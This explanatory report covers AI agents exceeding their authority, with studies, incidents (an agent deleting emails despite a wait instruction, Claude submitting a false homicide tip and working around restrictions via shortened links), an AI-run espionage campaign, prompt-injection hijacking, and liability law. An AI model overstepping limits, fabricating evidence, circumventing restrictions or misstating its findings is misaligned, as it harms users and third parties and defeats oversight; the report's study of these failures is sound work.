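A given agent also tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the configuration-task pairs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, that figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). A company whose agent does the same jobs every week should therefore be able to find many of the problems by trying each job a few times in a safe copy of its systems.

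### Do agents that ask overstep less?

In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before completing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The rate was lower in runs with consultation for every model and harness.

This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and they might have respected it in those tasks without asking. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the field of work, but this can't fully account for how tempting it was to exceed the limit in each task.

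The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the runs with overstepping, but in 214 of these it asked only after its first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, because it always replied, however many questions the agent asked, and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause. Requiring agents to ask in randomly chosen runs would test this more directly.

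### What users complain about

The largest collection of complaints from outside the laboratory comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

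| Group | Kinds of failure, with their share of complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | Running on without progress (15.4%), using too much time or money (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) | 29.0% |
| Instructions and plans | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course (11.5%), planning unwanted work (1.8%), not adapting to events (0.5%) | 26.8% |
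| Misreporting | Misstating its actions (10.3%), its surroundings (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Working outside the task (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking too much (1.2%), leaving its role (0.8%), overusing or over-empowering sub-agents (0.6%) | 15.7% |
| Social conduct | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) | 6.8% |
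| Privacy | Exposing information (2.5%) | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Passing the check but missing the point (1.9%) | 1.9% |

The posts include 276 complaints about agents that took a consequential action without asking and 81 about agents that asked too much. Nobody knows how many tasks these complaints came from, so the counts don't show how often either problem occurs. They may also underrepresent unnecessary questions, because people post about what annoys or alarms them, and an unnecessary question is mostly a small nuisance.

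Mittal and colleagues checked this by showing 73 experienced users examples of the failures and having each user rate five kinds. The users rated asking too much among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5. Of the 16 who rated flattery or excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, although it makes up only 1.3% of the Reddit complaints. Across all 23 kinds, a failure's share of complaints was practically uncorrelated (0.03) with the share of users who had experienced it.

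The posts also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The users expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to spot, and they considered acting without asking both serious and easy to miss. The posts are good evidence of what can go wrong, which is why the researchers collected them.

Incident databases have much the same weakness, because they depend on people reporting cases, but they can still show which kinds of failure occur under close supervision. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two such databases into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. The levels differed in what the person could do about a failure. A journalist whose chatbot declared its love in 2023 could close the window. In 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software company, deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out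 afterwards.

### The inbox that was too big

According to TechBriefly (2026), Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to the real one, it began deleting messages without waiting for approval.

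Yue sent the agent commands to stop from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue finally had to run to the computer that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", according to Yue's post, quoted in Fortune (2026). Yue published the story on 23 February 2026. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise affects later runs only if the software saves it where those runs will load it.

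Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* repeats Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction and the instruction to wait was lost in the summary. If Yue is right, the model no longer had the instruction and could not have followed it, although several reports describe the agent as ignoring it.

This also explains why weeks of successful testing gave false reassurance. The small inbox probably never held enough text to trigger compaction, so the fault couldn't appear during testing. PC Gamer called it a "rookie error", but trying an agent on a small sample first is otherwise sensible, and anyone who does so could make the same mistake.

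### The false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude in its own tests and its staff's use of the model (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

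The case that drew the most attention came from an automated test on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

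The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report. They then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, investigators could have spent much of those 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

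Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, so the model arguably broke no written rule, although nobody at Anthropic wanted it to invent evidence in a murder case. The model was also free to choose both the task and the steps, which made a complete list of prohibitions even harder to write.

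Most of the other cases had a different cause. Claude couldn't complete a task as given, so it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. It has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

The October report describes individual cases without giving a rate. Two other Anthropic investigations include totals, but these differ so widely that they mainly show how much the result depends on which runs are examined. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. In all four, a configuration error had connected Claude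 to the internet during a security test that it had been told was a simulation. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute.

Many of the 481 million transcripts come from runs with no internet access, in which Claude had no outside system to break into, and the search was limited to the most serious cases. In the 43 runs, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and a hacking task, with its usual cyber safeguards off. An office worker's agent operates under neither set of conditions, so neither figure is much help in estimating how often it will exceed its authorisation.

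### Four causes, and what a confirmation would catch

Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to overstep. Most involve lost instructions, ambiguous scope, pressure to finish or hostile text, but a few have other causes, such as outdated system documentation. These causes matter for oversight because a person asked to confirm an action sees the action but not what led to it. They can refuse, but they may not do so. In Anthropic's test, testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

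Requiring confirmation works best when an agent has lost an instruction. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue approved it, omitting the instruction from the summary would have done no harm, because Yue still remembered it. The first request to delete an email would have shown Yue that something was wrong.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of following an instruction that no longer serves its purpose. For example, an agent's memory may still contain last month's permission to share a folder after the project has ended. Asking for confirmation would help here too, provided the prompt shows which folder the agent is about to share and with whom.

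When the scope is ambiguous, whether human review catches a mistake depends on how visible the mistake is. Anybody who read the Philadelphia tip before the model submitted it would have refused, and the user with the broken code would probably have stopped the forum post on seeing their own code in it. The performer might well have approved the message with the extra venue details, because they didn't notice them or didn't mind. Clearer instructions would help too. A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the false tip without anyone having to read it. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's October report, Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

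Workarounds that come from pressure to finish are harder to catch because they can look like ordinary work. If the harness refuses an agent's request to open a page and the agent tries again through a shortened link, the person sees another request to read a web page. They would need to know about the refusal to recognise the workaround, so showing it beside the new request would help a lot. Confirmation works better when the workaround ends in something conspicuous, such as a payment.

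Hostile text is text that an attacker leaves where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. It may order an action or pretend to be a policy that allows one. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with hostile text and in 23.5% with ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a tedious approval process. All four models showed the same pattern. Perhaps developers have trained models to distrust commands in web pages, while ordinary pressure doesn't look suspicious. Attacks may still matter at least as much, because an attacker can aim for the most damaging action.

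A confirmation prompt will stop a crude attack, such as sending the user's files to an unfamiliar address, if the person reads the address. A forged policy is more dangerous because it can mislead the person too. If the prompt explains the purpose of the action, the model wrote that explanation after reading the forgery, and it may falsely say that the finance department has approved the transfer. The person then needs a way to check the approval outside the conversation, or the software needs a limit, such as a fixed list of recipients, that applies even when both the agent and the user have been misled.

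## What does autonomy change when people misuse AI?

Payment caps and fixed lists of recipients work because the agent's principal wants them. A criminal who runs an agent will leave them out. Criminals often lack labour, which autonomous agents can supply.

### Labour as a limit on harm

Many harmful projects need several skilled people, or one skilled person for a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute says that a real cyberattack chains together dozens of steps and takes human experts many hours, days or weeks. It estimated that people would need 20 hours to attack the small simulated company network it used as a test in spring 2026. At that rate, one person would need about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to attack 30 such networks.

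The fewer human decisions an agent needs, the more it loosens this limit. If AI does half the work, the same person can attack twice as many companies in the same time. At 80% it is five times as many, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. The multiplier is one divided by the share of work left to people, so the last few percentage points of automation raise it far more than the first fifty.

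Autonomy poses a separate risk from dangerous knowledge. An agent could save an expert criminal months of work without telling them anything new, while a chatbot with no autonomy could reveal a dangerous fact in one reply. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions helps prevent such replies, but it may do little to stop an agent from assisting with a long criminal project, because most of the steps look harmless.

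According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but it is highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

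People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Claude chose its own steps between those decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the person spent five to 20 minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such operations at once. The attackers' arrangement was much like the one that suits honest users, in which a person confirms only the most consequential actions.

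Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, too fast for anyone to confirm each one. It also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

This is good evidence that nobody confirmed each action, but weaker evidence for the percentage. An ordinary script can also carry out several operations per second. The attackers' own software kept track of each attack and managed the moves between phases, so some of the apparent autonomy was ordinary automation. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude. If people spent weeks building that software or checking results elsewhere, their share of the work was higher than the percentage implies.

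Some security researchers doubted the account when it came out. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could use to check the account, and that the attackers had mostly used familiar tools. Anthropic agrees about the tools, which were overwhelmingly open-source. Their use weakens the case that the attack was novel but supports the labour argument, because the attackers seem to have gained working hours more than knowledge.

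Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An attacker can tolerate much more failure than a company can. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of getting into each of 30 targets, it has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). A company would switch off an invoice agent that succeeded one time in ten. Attackers may therefore be able to usefully hand over longer tasks than a 50% time horizon suggests. Defenders have less freedom to experiment, because an agent that wrongly shuts down a live system harms the company it is meant to protect. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a similar warning from the NCSC's Dave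 Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

Evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers dozens of groups, but that count doesn't show how much of the work AI did for any of them. Like Claude, models from Google, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, according to Martin. Those cases weren't misuse, but an attacker would want the same access. Martin also reported in late September that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

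### A hardened network for $168

Newer models can do more without help than Claude could in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 20-hour attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months on a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weak path for models to find.

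The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. People chose the target and started each run, but nobody helped after that. An expert who charges $100 an hour would use up $168 in less than two hours.

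The test was easier than a real attack, however. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results don't reflect performance in public use. A member of the public therefore can't buy this break-in for $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A typical run lasted 15 hours, during which a security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. The setup error leaves it unclear how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

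The test shows that these models can complete a long attack on a well-built network without a person choosing any of the steps. Constantin reports that the institute said it supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

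### Where labour was not the main limit

Autonomy supplies labour, so it helps less when a project is short of something else. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed two propaganda campaigns that mostly needed people to believe them.

The Russian campaign targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators ran a fake research organisation and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They seem to have written much of what the organisation published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians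 using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators appeared to use it mostly to write reports for their superiors.

The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to offer articles to small and midsize publications. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared or were republished under their names between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one a month for each fake journalist. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and to draft messages to editors. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments. This would be the easiest part of the campaign to hand to an agent, but hardly anyone responded to the comments.

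NPR reports that OpenAI found across the campaigns that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. An agent can write many articles quickly, but an editor still has to accept them. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had already told Michigan Public (2024) that AI can increase the volume of content but doesn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people credibly.

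The operators of these campaigns barely tried autonomy, so the campaigns don't rule out that it could help propagandists. An agent that corresponded with editors for months could perhaps run 70 fake journalists instead of seven. But in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can improve both their quantity and their quality.

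### Fewer people who might refuse

A large criminal project normally needs accomplices, and any of them might refuse, confide in a friend or go to the police. Suppose each helper has an independent 5% chance of reporting the project. With ten helpers, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If AI agents replace eight of them, that chance falls to about 10%.

An agent can refuse too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But a model often has little context for judging a request. In the espionage campaign, the operators misled Claude about who they were and gave its sub-agents tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Someone working on such a project for weeks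 would have more chances to figure out its purpose, although the Russian campaign's local staff apparently never did.

Autonomy also lengthens the gap between an instruction and the harm it causes. Hours passed between approvals in the espionage campaign, and Anthropic found that Claude could resume an operation over several days without anyone having to reconstruct its progress. An agent with broad standing instructions might do harm weeks after its owner's last message, to a victim the owner never named. By then the owner may have disappeared, and it will be harder to show what they knew or intended. But agents tend to leave better records than people do. Claude, for example, wrote detailed notes on every phase of the attacks.

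An attacker doesn't need their own agent if the victim has one. SecurityWeek has reported attacks that used hostile text in emails and social media posts to hijack Claude and OpenAI's Atlas browser. A hijacked agent acts with the victim's permissions, and the victim pays for the computing. If the agent sends out files, the log will look much as it would if the agent had overstepped for a well-meaning user, so investigators have to find the planted text before they know there was an attacker.

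### What providers can see and stop

Someone who misuses Claude or ChatGPT has to describe each job to a large company, unlike someone who hires hackers. This gives AI providers an unusual chance to intervene. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both propaganda campaigns.

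Providers can also make their models harder to misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making 20 independent attempts with GPT-6 Astra would still succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a long run of refusals should attract attention. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers high-risk, and its monitoring systems check more of their activity, which should help catch harmful projects whose individual steps look harmless.

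Monitoring often detects misuse too late. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the attack lasted so long, and by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. An agent that finishes in five hours leaves much less time to notice a pattern.

It also works only on a provider's own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who move between companies' models, so each company sees only part of the project. One group used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and asked it to look into further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases models anyone can download. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider can see the requests or ban the account.

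## How does the law treat actions that nobody confirmed?

A court may have to decide who is responsible for what an AI agent did, whether or not anyone could have stopped it. American lawyers drafted rules for machine actions that no person reviewed in the 1990s, when the machines were mostly ordering systems that followed fixed instructions. Those rules still apply when an AI agent buys something. Newer AI laws and weapons policies define autonomy in other ways and attach different duties to it.

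### A contract that nobody read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model law for US states to adopt. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Unlike most definitions AI companies use, this one includes starting an action as well as carrying it out.

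Section 14 then lets such programs make contracts. Under West Virginia's version, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA. New York is the exception. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that the state has its own electronic signature law alongside the federal E-SIGN Act. The federal act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

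A reordering script and an AI agent both fit the UETA definition, because it depends on the absence of human review, not on who chose the steps. In their official comments, the drafters assumed that a program stays within its preset programming, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

### Varying levels of autonomy

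The EU's AI Act (2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Recital 12, which helps courts interpret the Act but isn't binding, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement. It excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined only by people. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a US advocacy group, similarly excludes conventional software that runs solely on predetermined rules.

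The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers two of the three ways to pay an invoice described earlier. It includes the agent and the workflow in which a language model only reads the invoice, since the model infers the amount from its input. It excludes the fixed script. The definition therefore depends much more on inference than on autonomy. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a system that asks before every action can still be an AI system.

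### Weapons that select their own targets

The US military has used a narrower definition since 2012. The current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank potential targets and time the shot, but it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

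In both cases a person activates the weapon, so the directive is about execution. The cases differ in how specific the person's choice was. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selected group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case the wording doesn't settle. A brigade sends a drone swarm to strike a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking targets a person selected.

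The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to confirm each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version also didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, because there may be no time to consult anybody.

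In 2016, US diplomats described the phrase "appropriate levels" as deliberately vague, according to Just Security, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from missile defence to drones, but it makes a breach hard to prove. The same weapon can also fall into a different category depending on the policy for using it. Altius drones, made by the US defence company Anduril, can run a whole mission on their own, but the military uses them as semi-autonomous weapons, with an operator reportedly making the final decision to attack.

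The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so a military AI agent that broke into networks and chose every step itself would not need senior review under it.

This directive may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order is dated 5 June and gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle. The update was therefore due by 3 September, but it isn't publicly clear whether the department met that deadline. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would put some of the testing rules into statute and require the department to report incidents, but it doesn't specify what human judgement involves.

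### Decisions about people in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agent that rejected people's loan applications without human involvement would fall under this rule. An agent that paid a supplier's invoice normally wouldn't, because the rule protects individuals, not companies.

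Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So a bank may let software decide first and bring in an employee only when somebody objects.

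An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the software's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this in the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

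Under the ruling, what determines the result matters more than who formally decides it. If an agent recommends which tenants to accept and the landlord almost always agrees, the recommendation may count as the decision. But the court didn't say how often a person must disagree before the recommendation stops being decisive, so a company can't work out a safe rate of disagreement from the judgment.

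In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, provided there are safeguards. The act still counts a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so it remains solely automated if an employee approves it without reviewing it.

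### Oversight without confirming each action

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

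None of this requires a person to approve each action beforehand. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context, so a provider could argue that monitoring and a reliable way to stop the system are enough for a fast system whose actions people can reverse. The argument is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, because stopping the system doesn't recall an email it has already sent.

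The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to per-action confirmation, but it applies to what people do with the match rather than to each step the software takes. Lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control or asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

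Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The invoice agent and most coding agents aren't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to them even then.

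### "The AI did it"

If an action that no person confirmed goes wrong, the organisation that used the AI may argue that the AI was responsible. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

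Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

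Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't settle who is liable for AI agents, though people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave wrong information, which Moffatt relied on, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company is bound by a contract that its software made.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute doesn't make anybody liable by itself. The plaintiff still has to show that the defendant did something it is legally liable for, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. When an agent chooses its own steps, the argument that the harm was unforeseeable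 may rest on much the same evidence as the barred argument that the agent acted autonomously.

### Why the law of agents doesn't fit

The law has detailed rules for agents, meaning people who act on behalf of others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, both sides must consent to the relationship, and the agent owes the principal loyalty and is subject to the principal's control. Software "agents" can't consent or owe a duty, so the *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

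The mismatch between agency law and AI agents matters in practice when an agent exceeds its instructions. A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. If a purchasing clerk ignores a spending limit, a court can question the clerk about that belief. The company may still have to pay the seller under the rule of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably relied on how the company presented the clerk, but it can sue the clerk for the loss. An AI agent may leave a long record of its reasoning, but it has no money and nobody can sue it.

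Treating software as a tool avoids these difficulties by attributing its actions to the user. That works well for a script, whose owner could have checked what it would do. It seems harsher for an agent when a developer trained it, the user gave it one sentence of instructions, and neither foresaw the particular action. Still, the user chose to leave it unattended, and the seller had no say in that.

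### Bills that would make developers pay

Several proposals in the United States would move more of the cost to developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Under another bill, the CLAIM Act proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could sue AI developers more easily (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

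In a separate model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models when those models cause catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the "absence of human control". Removing the need to prove absence of control matters for unconfirmed actions, because the parties could otherwise spend years disputing whether a person who approved some of an agent's steps was in control.

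The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Compensation can cover the destruction of private data, so someone whose agent deleted their family photos might have a claim. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are what a purchasing agent is most likely to cause.

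### Forty wheelsets

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop in Ohio gives an AI agent access to the shop's wholesale account and tells it to "keep the shop stocked". One night the agent reads an email from a racing club asking what winter servicing would cost. It concludes that the shop will need parts and orders 40 wheelsets for $6,000 on the wholesaler's website. The club only wants a price, and the owner wouldn't have bought any wheelsets. Nobody confirms the order or knows about it until the boxes arrive.

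The order probably binds the owner. Ohio has adopted UETA, so the lack of human review doesn't prevent a contract. Section 9 of the act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the wholesaler can show in any manner. Here the wholesaler can point to the account, the access and the standing mandate. The owner's private wishes don't help much, because the wholesaler received an ordinary order from an existing customer.

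Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it and they act promptly. The rule fits this case badly. The owner was asleep and so made no error on the wholesaler's website. If the site showed a basket before payment, it also offered a chance to correct the order, and the shop's agent continued without using it.

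The general law of mistake remains. US courts sometimes release a party from a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. Forty wheelsets is a plausible order for a busy shop, but 40,000 isn't. Details like these change the likely result:

| What is different | Does the order bind the owner? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably | The owner, apart from what the wholesaler takes back |
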